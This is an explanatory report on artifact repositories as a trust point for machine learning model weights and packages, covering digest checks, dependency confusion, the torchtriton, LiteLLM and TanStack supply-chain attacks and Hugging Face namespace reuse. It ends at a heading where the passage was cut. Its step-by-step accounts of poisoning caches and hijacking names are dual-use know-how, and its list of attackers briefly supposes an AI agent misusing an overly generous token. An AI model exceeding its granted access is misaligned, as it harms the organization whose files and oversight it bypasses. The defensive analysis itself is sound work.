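# Artifact repositories as a trust point for machine learning model weights and dependencies

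## What artifact repositories do and why others rely on them

An artifact repository is a server that stores built software files, called artifacts, and delivers them to the people and machines that need them. An artifact can be a package of Python code, a container image (a program bundled with the system files it needs to run), or the file that holds a trained model. Companies run artifact repositories so that their developers and build machines can fetch everything from one place instead of from dozens of sites on the internet.

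Much of what passes through an artifact repository comes from elsewhere. Nearly every program needs other people's packages to run, and these dependencies usually have dependencies of their own. Authors publish them in public registries, open repositories that each serve one kind of package, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Machine learning projects also use model hubs, which are public repositories for models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. Most of a model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are stored in one or more large files.

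Artifactory, JFrog's widely used repository product, supports several types of repository, according to the company's *Repository Management*. A local repository holds the organization's own artifacts. A remote repository, or proxy, fetches artifacts from an outside source on request and keeps copies. A virtual repository puts any number of local and remote ones behind a single address. One server can host all of these types for many formats at once. JFrog's *Repository Support for Package Clients* covers Docker images, Debian and Conda packages and, more recently, plugins for AI agents. Sonatype's Nexus is an alternative. Tamás Cservenák wrote its forerunner, Proximity, in 2005 because he had a slow ADSL line, and Sonatype later hired him to build Nexus. The original purpose was therefore speed, and the security role was added later.

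A company can install Artifactory or Nexus on its own machines or rent a repository as a cloud service. JFrog offers Artifactory both ways, and according to its support note *ARTIFACTORY* (Hen, 2024), Hugging Face support was fully released for self-hosted servers in version 7.77. Users type much the same commands in either case, but responsibility for fixing flaws differs. On a self-hosted server, the customer's own staff must install a fix before it protects anyone. A cloud vendor can update the servers for its customers, who then depend on the vendor's staff and on whatever keeps one customer's files separate from another's.

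A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the digest, so a matching digest shows that the file is the same one somebody recorded earlier, but not who made it. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key holder signed it. However, signatures protect only those who check them. Python's *PEP 458*, a proposal for PyPI to sign its package metadata (the index data listing which versions exist, where they are and what their digests are), notes that clients such as pip would need additional work to verify the signatures.

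### One training job

Suppose a law firm wants to fine-tune `legal-pegasus`, a text-summarizing model on Hugging Face, on its own case files. The job runs on a GPU machine that has no route to the open internet but can reach the firm's Artifactory server, which fetches files from PyPI and Hugging Face for it. The job needs the model and `transformers`, the Python package that loads it.

The engineers first configure two client programs to use the server. For pip, Python's standard installer, they set the address of a package index. For Hugging Face's client, they set one environment variable to the repository's address and another to an access token, as JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes. Both clients connect over HTTPS and check the server's certificate, which shows that they have reached the machine entitled to that name, but not that the machine is delivering the right files.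 The job also uses its settings without checking them, so anyone who can edit that address can send the job, token included, to a different server.

Next, pip gets the list of available package versions from the server, picks one and downloads it. The server may attach a digest to the download link, and pip compares the file with it. This comparison mostly catches broken downloads. According to *Secure installs*, from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, it is not a useful guard against tampering because the digest also comes from the remote side, so whoever can replace the file can replace the digest too. By default, then, pip has no defense against remote tampering, and installing a package can immediately run code from it. The `--only-binary :all:` option makes pip refuse source distributions, which it would have to build first, but the package's ordinary code still runs as soon as the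 job imports it.

The engineers can do much better by keeping their own copy of the digests. In hash-checking mode, pip reads digests from a requirements file, the project's list of packages and exact versions, and rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPA made the mode all-or-nothing because an attacker needs only one unchecked package to get code in. One digest anywhere in the list turns the mode on for every package, including dependencies. Since version 26.2, teams have been able to relax this with a flag that makes pip check only the packages that have digests.

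Debian's *repeatable-installs.md*, a copy of pip's own documentation, says hash-checking protects even against a compromise of PyPI or of the certificate system behind HTTPS. The same reasoning applies to the firm's Artifactory server. But the firm still has to trust that the digests came from good files when somebody recorded them. pip can display the digests of files it has just downloaded, and PyPA recommends this as a convenient way to start the list. If the server was already sending out a bad file that day, the list now contains the bad file's digest, and pip will reject the good file.

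The model is checked less strictly. The job calls `snapshot_download` with the model's name and a revision, here a 40-character commit hash that identifies one exact version on the Hub. Without a revision, it gets the latest version. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the server gives the client each file's commit hash, size and etag, a label that web servers attach to a particular version of a file. In an ordinary download, the client then counts the bytes and raises an error if the total is wrong.

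The file-size check catches a dropped connection, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who had changed some of the weights, because overwriting a number in place doesn't change the file's length. The download function also doesn't accept a digest that the engineers have recorded themselves, so it has no counterpart to pip's hash-checking mode. The commit hash doesn't fill that role, because the client uses it to request a version and doesn't recompute it from the files that arrive.

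Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a separate command, `hf cache verify`, that compares files on disk with the Hub's checksums and exits with an error if any differ. Somebody has to remember to run it, and the checksums still come from a server. The law firm's GPU machine can't reach the Hub, so it would presumably have to get the checksums through Artifactory, the same server whose files it is checking.

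Finally, the job loads the model and starts training. The package's code now runs with all of the job's permissions, including read access to the firm's case files. Loading a model in some formats can also run code embedded in the file.

### Four kinds of reliance

Most of the checks in this example concern whether files are genuine, which is what people usually worry about when they rely on a repository. A firm can remove most of that reliance for packages by keeping its own digests, but it has to build the equivalent check for models itself.

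People also rely on a repository to keep private files private. JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases* lists models trained on proprietary data, which their owners can't share publicly, as one reason for an internal model repository. The law firm's fine-tuned model is an example. Once training ends, the job uploads the new weights to a local repository, and those weights may well contain passages from the case files. Digests don't protect against leaks, because a leaked copy has the same digest as the original. Privacy depends on the server's access rules, which an administrator can easily loosen. JFrog documents an anonymous access setting that lets clients use Artifactory without logging in.

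Teams also rely on artifact repositories for availability. JFrog's list of reasons includes the risk that public models disappear or download slowly. In a post that also promotes its product, JFrog says a single fine-tuned language model can reach 70 GB, and describes hundreds of developers, training jobs and GPU clusters that all need the same model at once. An internal copy solves this problem but creates a smaller one, because jobs that start on a clean machine can't run when the internal server is down. Digests don't help with availability either. The pip documentation recommends hash-checking as a labor-saving alternative to a private index of approved packages, but acknowledges that it lacks a private index's availability benefits. The need for availability can also conflict with the other kinds of reliance, because a team that depends on the server every hour has a reason to delay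 the restart that an urgent fix requires.

A remote repository sends requests to outside servers on its users' behalf, and it can often reach internal machines too. Its users and the owners of those machines rely on it to send requests only where its administrators intended, a reliance that is easy to overlook. A flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to places the user couldn't reach is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The law firm cut its GPU machine off from the internet, but the repository still connects the two, so the isolation is only as good as the repository's control over its own requests. Artifactory limits this exposure for models because JFrog supports only the Hub's address as an outside source for Hugging Face repositories. Remote repositories for other package types use other sources. The server may also hold credentials for outside services. To fetch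 private models from the Hub, for example, an administrator creates a read token there and enters it in Artifactory's settings.

### Who might attack

The possible attackers differ mainly in where they stand when they start, and this decides which checks get in their way.

- A malicious publisher uploads a harmful package or model to a public registry or hub and waits for people to download it. Nobody has tampered with the file, so its digest matches, and a repository that works perfectly will deliver it.
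- Someone with a stolen publisher account puts out a harmful release under a name that people already trust. A firm that has fixed an older version and its digest is safe from this until somebody updates the list.
- An outsider exploits a flaw in the repository server. Depending on the flaw, this attacker may be able to swap files, read private ones, shut the server down or send requests from it. Digests that the firm keeps elsewhere would expose a swapped package, though not a stolen model.
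- A low-privileged insider, or an automated agent, already has a valid token. It could be a contractor's token, or one that an AI agent uses to launch training jobs. This attacker may need no flaw in the software at all, only a permission that somebody set too generously.

In Artifactory's older layout for Hugging Face repositories, which JFrog scheduled for deprecation in June 2026, one such permission, Delete/Overwrite, determines whether a user can replace an existing version of a model. If a user with the permission uploads a model under an existing version number, the new upload replaces the old one, and the Artifactory-generated hash no longer retrieves the earlier files. If the user lacks the permission, the server returns an error. A training job that requests a replaced version by name would get the new files, and the client's size check would not detect the change because it would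 compare them with the replacement's own size.

### Terms for flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when somebody finds or uses it. A CVE is a vulnerability's public identifier, assigned by an authorized organization, often the software's own vendor. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, and in current versions of the system a score of 9.0 or higher is "critical". The KEV catalog is the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

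NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS does not measure risk. The database publishes only base scores, which describe the innate characteristics of a flaw and aren't adjusted for a particular organization. A repository flaw therefore gets the same score whether a company uses the server for a few test projects or to supply every build machine. A score of 10.0 can also reflect missing information, because the database scores a flaw as the worst case when the vendor publishes no details.

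A KEV entry is a different kind of evidence because it records what attackers have done. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update, to be listed. Failed attempts by real attackers count as exploitation, but scanning and publishing working exploit code do not. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set patching priorities by KEV status, how exposed the machine is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much technical damage it allows. Exposure can understate the risk from a flaw in an internal repository, which may have no public address but still supply the software for every machine that has one.

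## How a package request is resolved, fetched and cached

The law firm's training job needs `transformers`, but its requirements file may give only a version range, such as `transformers>=5.0`. With pip and a virtual repository in Artifactory, getting from that range to an installed package takes six steps.

1. pip asks the virtual repository which versions of `transformers` exist.
2. Artifactory merges the indexes of the local and remote repositories behind that address and returns a single list.
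3. pip discards the versions outside the range and normally picks the highest one left. It does the same for every dependency, and for their dependencies, until it has a set of versions that fit together.
4. pip requests the chosen file. Artifactory looks in the local repositories, then in the caches of the remote ones, and only then at the outside sources. According to JFrog's *Virtual Repositories*, administrators can rearrange repositories within each of these groups but can't change the order of the groups. If the file comes from outside, the server keeps a copy.
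5. pip compares the file's digest with the one in the index or, in hash-checking mode, with the firm's own record.
6. pip installs the package, which can already run some of its code. npm, the standard installer for JavaScript, also used to run scripts supplied by each dependency, and stopped doing so by default only in July 2026.

Developers upload files to a local repository, but nobody can upload to a remote one. According to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, users can delete files from a remote repository's cache but can't add any, so the cache holds whatever the outside source delivered when someone first requested each file. A flaw in the server can break this rule and allow cache poisoning, in which a cache stores false content and serves it as genuine. The outside source may itself be a remote repository on another Artifactory server, so a file can pass through several caches before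 it reaches a job. Nexus has the same three types of repository, which Sonatype calls hosted, proxy and group.

### A higher version from the wrong source

Suppose the firm's developers have written a package called `casetools` and keep it in a local repository, where the newest version is 1.4. An outsider learns the name, perhaps from an error message someone pasted into a public forum, and uploads a different package called `casetools` to PyPI with the version number 99.0. PyPI accepts the upload because nobody else has registered the name there.

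The job's requirements file contains the line `casetools>=1.2`. Artifactory merges the two indexes and returns 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 99.0. All four satisfy the requirement, so pip requests the highest, 99.0. The local repositories and the caches don't have that file, so Artifactory fetches it from PyPI. The digest matches because the index entry for 99.0 also came from PyPI. The outsider's code now runs with access to the case files, and Artifactory keeps a copy of the package for the next job.

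This attack is called dependency confusion, and it needs no software flaw. Searching local repositories first doesn't prevent it, because search order matters only when two repositories hold the same version, and only PyPI has a 99.0. JFrog states that Artifactory searches all the included repositories when a request is for the latest version. Narrowing the range to `casetools>=1.2,<2` would exclude 99.0 but not a public 1.99. If the firm asks for exactly 1.4, the job gets the firm's own file because local repositories are searched first.

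Teams without a virtual repository often give pip two addresses, one private and one public. Google Cloud, which offers a repository product called Artifact Registry, notes that pip provides no way to control the search order in that case. To improve speed, Sonatype's *Managing Repository Groups* recommends listing Maven Central, the main public source for Java, above smaller remote repositories if most components come from there, so that the server makes fewer requests that find nothing. But that order would favor the public copy of any name that exists in both places.

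The best-known case in machine learning is torchtriton. PyTorch, a framework for training models, published nightly test builds on its own package index, and those builds depended on `torchtriton`, a package from the same index. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package of that name to PyPI. Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* quotes PyTorch's explanation that PyPI's index takes precedence, so pip installed the malicious package instead of PyTorch's own. According to Bitdefender's *PyTorch identifies malicious dependency in its nightly build*, the malicious package collected environment variables, SSH keys and other files from the user's home directory, and sent them out in encrypted DNS queries.

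PyTorch warned everyone who had installed a Linux nightly build through pip between December 25 and December 30. The stable releases were safe. PyTorch told users to uninstall the packages and purge pip's cache, since a cached copy could otherwise remain on their machines after the packages were uninstalled.

### Genuine releases from hijacked publishers

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account or release process can publish a malicious version from the right source, under the right name and with a matching digest, so they don't need a name collision. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm this way. It stole publishing credentials from machines that had installed an infected package, then used them to infect the packages those victims maintained. GitHub, which runs npm, has since described a pattern of attacks that quickly spread malware to hundreds of open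 source projects.

Two attacks in 2026 particularly affected AI developers. The first hit LiteLLM, a Python package for calling many companies' language models through one interface. In March, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI that collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces these versions to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already exploited.

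Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program imported the package. Version 1.82.8 also contained a `.pth` file, which Python reads whenever it starts. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was therefore enough for the code to run, even if no program imported it. Refusing source distributions would not have helped, because a prebuilt package can also contain a `.pth` file.

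PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the release 1 hour and 12 minutes later. In those roughly two and a half hours, users downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a lower count by Daniel Hnyk, who found 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public data but assumed the versions were available for only 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is better because it covers the full period from upload to quarantine. The same campaign also hit the `telnyx` package, which stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

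The second attack hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, on May 11. Here the attacker stole no password or stored token. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a particular automated workflow on GitHub and the workflow gets a short-lived token for each run. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker got into that workflow through its build cache:

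- The attacker proposed a code change from their own copy of the project. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built the proposed code, with no approval from a maintainer.
- The code wrote malicious files into a cache that all of the project's workflows shared, under the label that the release workflow would later look up. The attacker then reverted the proposal to an empty change and closed it.
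- About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release workflow started, restored the poisoned cache and ran the malicious files.
- The malware read the short-lived token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. TanStack wrote that an outside researcher detected them within 20 minutes, though in its own timeline the first public report came at about 19:50, half an hour after the first versions appeared. The number of downloads is unknown, and TanStack listed it as an open question for npm. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the files because npm's policy forbids removing a package that other packages depend on, so they stayed installable for hours until npm's staff took them down.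 TanStack considered itself lucky because the malware broke the project's tests, and a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours.

On a victim's machine, the malware stole cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials, then infected and republished any packages the victim maintained. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 9.6 and advises treating any machine that installed an affected version that day as compromised.

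*Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates and told all Mac users to update by June 12. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was hit on the same day. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to Grafana users.

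An artifact repository can extend such an attack. The first job that requests the bad version pulls it into the company's cache, and from then on Artifactory checks that cache before the outside source. When PyPI or npm removes the file, the company's copy remains until somebody deletes it, and any job that requests that exact version can still get it. The repository can also make the public download count too low, because one download from PyPI may supply hundreds of machines behind a company's server. Automated builds can inflate the count, because a build that starts from scratch many times a day adds a download each time. The figure of 119,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many machines installed LiteLLM's bad versions.

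### How well the defenses work

A lockfile records the exact version and digest of every package an application installs, including indirect dependencies. Commands such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` generate lockfiles. According to PyPI, the output of `pip freeze` is not a lockfile because it lists versions without digests.

LiteLLM provides unusually good evidence for pinning versions. Users normally install it about 1,700 times a minute, and they installed the bad versions at a little under half that rate. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installs took whatever version was latest, so the rest escaped because something held them to an older one. A version number was enough to hold them there, even without a digest.

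Developers can't rely on the packages they use to set strict version limits. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version ranges that allowed the compromised releases. An application's lockfile overrides those ranges, so it would have kept the compromised releases out unless a developer regenerated it during the two and a half hours they were available.

Source priority deals with dependency confusion more directly. In Artifactory, an administrator can change step 2 of the request by turning on Priority Resolution for the law firm's local repository. According to JFrog's *Other Settings*, the server then merges indexes only from the priority repositories, so the index pip receives would list `casetools` 1.2 to 1.4 but not 99.0. But if the package is missing from the priority repositories, Artifactory falls back on the others. Pip could therefore be offered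 99.0 if a developer deletes `casetools` from the local repository or lists it as a requirement before uploading it. The setting also doesn't work for several package types, including Debian and Rust.

Name reservation covers that gap by registering the internal name on the public registry before an attacker does. After the attack, PyTorch renamed its dependency to `pytorch-triton` and reserved that name with a dummy package, according to PUPUWEB's *PyTorch-nightly Dependency Chain Compromised* (2023). However, a firm has to do this for every internal package, and each reservation makes an internal name public.

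Neither source priority nor name reservation helps against a hijacked publisher. All the TanStack packages had names beginning with `@tanstack/`, a prefix npm reserves for the project, and the malicious versions came from the project's own release workflow.

A waiting period helps in that case. The installer ignores any version younger than, say, three days, which gives researchers and registry staff time to find and remove malware. A one-day wait would have kept out the bad versions of LiteLLM and `telnyx`, and almost certainly TanStack's too. OpenAI had been rolling out such a setting, `minimumReleaseAge`, after an earlier incident. It reported that the two affected devices didn't yet have the new configuration, which it said would have prevented the download. This is OpenAI's account of its own near miss, but the timing supports it. Setting the rule machine by machine leaves each machine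 exposed until it is configured. Enforcing the wait in the company's artifact repository would cover every machine that downloads through it.

Waiting to install a new release works less well when few people are checking it for malware. The fake torchtriton package affected users for up to five days, so a three-day wait would have protected only those who installed it in the first three days. A package aimed at one law firm could go unnoticed for much longer. Attackers can also write malware that does nothing for the first week.

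If everybody waits to install new releases, malware could go undiscovered, depending on who usually finds it. An outside researcher caught the TanStack attack, and PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan new packages, which they can do without installing anything on a machine that matters. But PyPI also received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and some might have come later if more people had been waiting.

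The main drawback of the waiting period is that it also delays security fixes. With a three-day wait, a fix released on Monday morning reaches the firm's machines on Thursday morning, and attackers can spend those days studying what it changed. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates to a project's dependencies, skip the wait for security updates by default.

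This kind of exemption only works for fixes that somebody has labeled as fixes, so one that a maintainer releases quietly among other changes will wait like any other version. The update tool and the installer also have separate settings, so Dependabot may propose the fix within the hour while pip, with its own three-day rule, still will not install it. pip lets a user set the wait to zero for a single command, and the firm would want to decide in advance who may do that.

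### What npm and PyPI changed in 2026

pip 26.0 let users exclude packages uploaded after a fixed date, and PyPI announced that version 26.1 would accept a relative period such as three days. Users have to turn this filter on. PyPI also began to quarantine packages automatically when trusted reporters flag them, as it did with `telnyx`. According to Stéphane Robert's blog post on install scripts, PyPI freezes releases after fourteen days, which should stop someone with a stolen publisher's token from adding a new file to an old, trusted version.

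npm changed more. Version 12, released in July, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also refuses dependencies that point to a Git repository or a web address instead of the npm registry. This second change matters because Git dependencies offered a way around the first. A Git dependency could include a settings file that replaced the `git` program itself, and so run code even for users who had turned scripts off, as GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains.

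These defaults would have stopped the TanStack malware from running at installation, because the infected packages started it through a Git dependency. They wouldn't stop malicious code in a package's ordinary files, which runs when a program imports the package. npm now also blocks automatic builds of packages with native code, and Robert expects this to break some projects' automated builds.

Robert reports that pnpm, an alternative to the JavaScript installer npm, has enforced a 24-hour waiting period by default since April, while npm has offered one since February but leaves it off by default. Dependabot began waiting three days by default in July.

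Other changes make it harder to publish a bad version. In June, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from modifying caches they share with other workflows, and by default its standard tool for fetching code no longer fetches untrusted pull requests in the most commonly exploited situations. Together, these changes close the route the TanStack attacker took. In the same month, npm began making high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, to give the real owner time to react.

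npm is also restricting long-lived tokens that let automated systems skip the second login factor. Since the summer these tokens can no longer add maintainers or create new tokens, and GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending their power to publish directly.

npm and PyPI both steer maintainers toward trusted publishing as the replacement. It removes the kind of stored token that betrayed LiteLLM, and LiteLLM adopted it after the March attack. But TanStack was already using it in May, and concluded that any code running in an approved workflow can obtain a token and publish with no further review. In October a flaw in npm's trusted publishing itself left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers, according to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*.

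Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May, adds the missing review. A new version stays unpublished until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, but projects have to opt in. The protection an approval step adds depends on which credentials the approver must present. In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time on both PyPI and Docker. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that they used stolen tokens for GitHub's command-line tool both to push the malicious packages and to approve them.

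## How model weights are stored, named and downloaded

A model comes as a folder of files, whereas pip usually downloads a package as a single file. Hubs call this folder a model repository, and the server that stores it is the artifact repository. The folder contains the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's layers so that the loading program can put each weight in the right place, and tokenizer files that list the pieces of text the model works with and the number assigned to each. Some model repositories also include Python code for loading an unusual design.

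GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 26 files on the Hub. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* shows that 11 of them are weight files, totaling 5.6 GB. Most of these are the same model saved for different programs, and a PyTorch user needs only one, at 548 MB. The choice of file affects download time, and it also affects security because loading some formats can run code.

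### Large files outside Git

The Hub keeps model repositories in Git, the version control system that programmers use for source code. Copying a Git repository normally fetches every version of every file, so copying a model with ten versions would mean downloading ten sets of weights. Hugging Face's *Xet* explains that, to avoid this, Git stores a small pointer file in place of each large file, and the weights go into separate remote storage. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* says the pointer contains the large file's size and SHA-256 digest.

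Git computes a version's commit hash from a record of all its files, including the pointer, which contains the digest of the weights. Changing one weight would therefore change the digest, the pointer and the commit hash. Anyone who got the commit hash from a trustworthy source could check the entire model by recomputing these values in turn, but Hugging Face's client doesn't do this check.

The Hub's original system for large files, Git LFS, stores a whole new copy of a file when any part of it changes. Hugging Face has been replacing it with Xet, which splits files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores each distinct chunk once. Hugging Face bought the company behind Xet in August 2024 and made Xet the default for new users in May 2025. By July 2025 it had moved 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes to Xet, according to its *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025).

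Cutting a file every 64 KB would work badly, because inserting five bytes near the start would shift every later boundary and make every later chunk look new. Xet lets the content decide where to cut. As Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* sets out, the client reads the file byte by byte and updates a 64-bit number *h*:

*h* ← 2*h* + T[*b*]

Here *b* is the latest byte, T is a fixed table of 256 random-looking constants, and *h* keeps only its lowest 64 bits. The client ends a chunk when the top 16 bits of *h* are all zero, which in random data happens about once every 2^16 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB. It cuts no earlier than 8 KiB and no later than 128 KiB into a chunk. Each doubling shifts a byte's contribution one bit to the left, so the contribution is gone after 64 more bytes. Boundaries therefore depend on nearby content, and an insertion usually changes only one or two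 chunks.

This rolling hash only determines where to cut the file into chunks, so it does not protect against tampering. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft specification of the protocol, describes a separate cryptographic digest for each chunk, computed with BLAKE3. A tree of further digests combines these into one hash for the file.

To download a file, the client sends its file hash to the storage server and gets back an ordered list of chunks and short-lived addresses for fetching them. It then fetches, decompresses and joins the chunks. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires the client to reject data of the wrong length, but the steps it lists don't include recomputing any hashes. A client could add that step, because by then it has both the chunks and the file hash.

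JFrog gives the example of a 50 GB model in which fine-tuning changes 2% of the weights. Git LFS would store and transfer another 50 GB, while Xet would transfer only the changed chunks. The saving depends on where the changes are. At 2 bytes per weight, a 64 KiB chunk contains 32,768 weights, so if the changed 2% were scattered at random, practically every chunk would contain some changed weights. Xet saves a lot when somebody retrains only a few layers, but it will save very little if the law firm's fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model.

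### What size does to checking

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB, or about 2.1 million chunks. A 1 Gbit/s connection carries at most 125 MB a second, so the download takes about 19 minutes. If a hundred GPU machines each fetched the model over that connection, they would need 31 hours in total. Teams therefore download a large model once and serve it from a cache.

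Checking a digest means reading the whole file. A processor that computes SHA-256 at 300 MB a second needs nearly eight minutes for 140 GB. This adds almost no time to a download at 1 Gbit/s, because the processor can hash the data faster than it arrives. Downloading the model from a nearby cache at 10 Gbit/s takes under two minutes, so the check takes about four times as long as the download. If a job starts from a copy on its own disk, there is no download, and the check delays an expensive machine by nearly eight minutes. Many newer processors have instructions that make SHA-256 several times faster, but a team in a hurry still has a reason to skip the check in the setup that relies most on a cache.

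Hugging Face's client keeps a cache on each machine. It normally names each large file by its SHA-256 digest, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. When a job requests a model, the client looks in the folder for the requested commit and uses the file if it exists. The client doesn't hash the file during this lookup, so if an intruder overwrites the cached weights, the next job will probably load the altered version. Several programs share this cache layout, including `transformers` and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

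An administrator could detect such a change without contacting any server by recomputing each large file's digest and comparing it with the file's name. This check would miss the change if the intruder had also renamed the file to match its new digest and redirected the links to it.

### Container registries and internal mirrors

Some teams package models like container images and keep them in an OCI registry, a server that follows Open Container Initiative formats. An image has layers, which are bundles of files, and a manifest that lists each layer's digest. One layer might hold a model's weights and another its tokenizer. Different images can share a layer, much as models on the Hub can share chunks.

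A job can request an image by tag, such as `latest`, or by the digest of its manifest. The publisher can move a tag to a different image at any time, but a digest always refers to the same one. Container clients such as Docker's also recompute digests from the data they receive. A team that requests its models by digest therefore gets a check that Hugging Face's client doesn't perform, provided the digest came from somewhere other than the registry.

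An internal repository can also mirror the Hub, as the law firm's Artifactory server does. Artifactory has offered this since 2023 and now supports Xet directly. Opening a route from the GPU machine to the Hub instead would be awkward, because the machine would also need access to the content delivery network, a separate set of servers that delivers the Hub's files larger than a few megabytes.

### What a name and a commit identify

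Every model on the Hub has a name made up of an account and a model, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. Only one account can hold a name at a time. The name doesn't identify which version a job will get, so the client also accepts a revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash.

The default branch, `main`, moves whenever the owner uploads something new. A tag such as `v1.0` can also change, because the owner can delete it and create it again on a different commit. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, therefore flags model downloads that specify a branch, a tag or no revision at all, according to Bandit's *B615*.

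A revision can also refer to a pull request, a change that somebody has proposed and the owner may not have accepted. The command-line client downloads the pull request's files if the user gives a label such as `refs/pr/5`. The files arrive under the owner's account name, though a stranger may have written them. The client converts these labels to commit hashes, as it does branches and tags. If somebody sends the law firm a commit hash for a well-known model, the engineers should check that it belongs to the main branch.

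Pinning a commit means putting its full hash in the request. This protects a job from later changes at the source, whether the owner uploads a new version, moves a tag or loses the account to a thief. If somebody else takes over the account name, the download will fail because the new owner's repository won't contain the old commit. Git's hash function, SHA-1, is weak against an attacker who prepares two files with the same hash in advance, but nobody is known to be able to match the hash of a commit that already exists.

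Pinning a download to a commit doesn't protect against the server, which could still send the wrong weights for that commit. Pinning also doesn't show that the chosen version was safe, or keep it available if the owner deletes it. The Hub's Storage Buckets, a newer kind of storage, have no Git history and therefore no commits to pin.

*The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for how firmly a request identifies an artifact. A named model with no fixed version scores at most 1, and a pinned revision scores 2. A score of 3 requires further support, such as a signature or a verified checksum. Brandes argues that the score should be at least as high as the power the artifact is given, which is also rated up to 3. By this rule, a pinned commit would be enough for a model in a test environment but not for one that runs its own code in production. The scale is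 one researcher's proposal, but it fits what the Hugging Face client checks.

### When an account name changes hands

When an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how attackers could exploit this and called the technique model namespace reuse.

- **Deletion.** The owner deletes the account, and its models go with it. Programs that request a model by name get an error until an attacker registers the account and uploads a malicious model under the old name. The downloads then start working again.
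- **Transfer.** The owner moves a model to another account, perhaps after a merger, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The owner later deletes the old account. An attacker who registers it and uploads a model with the old name overrides the redirect.

A deletion causes an outage that users may notice, but after a transfer every program keeps working, so nobody has a reason to update the name in their code.

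Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for building and running models, lets customers deploy selected Hugging Face models. Unit 42 found models that Google still marked as verified even though their owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their servers. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

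The same approach worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the machine that served the model. This gave them a foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the demonstrations. They also found models with reusable names on Kaggle, Google's data science site, and references to such models in thousands of open-source projects. Some references were in default settings and example notebooks, which a quick search of a project's main code could miss.

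Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalog every day for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks those models from being deployed. Daily scans shorten the exposure, but a scan that checks only for missing accounts would not detect an account that an attacker had re-registered since the previous scan. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but describes no fix by either. It considers the core problem unsolved for anyone who requests models by name alone.

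It recommends pinning commits, searching code for reusable names, and keeping internal copies of important models after scanning them. Without an internal copy, a job with a pinned commit stops working when the original disappears. A mirror that fetches on request gives less protection than a deliberate copy, because when a job requests `main`, the mirror has to check the Hub for the current commit, which could come from an attacker's repository.

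### A fake OpenAI model and its download count

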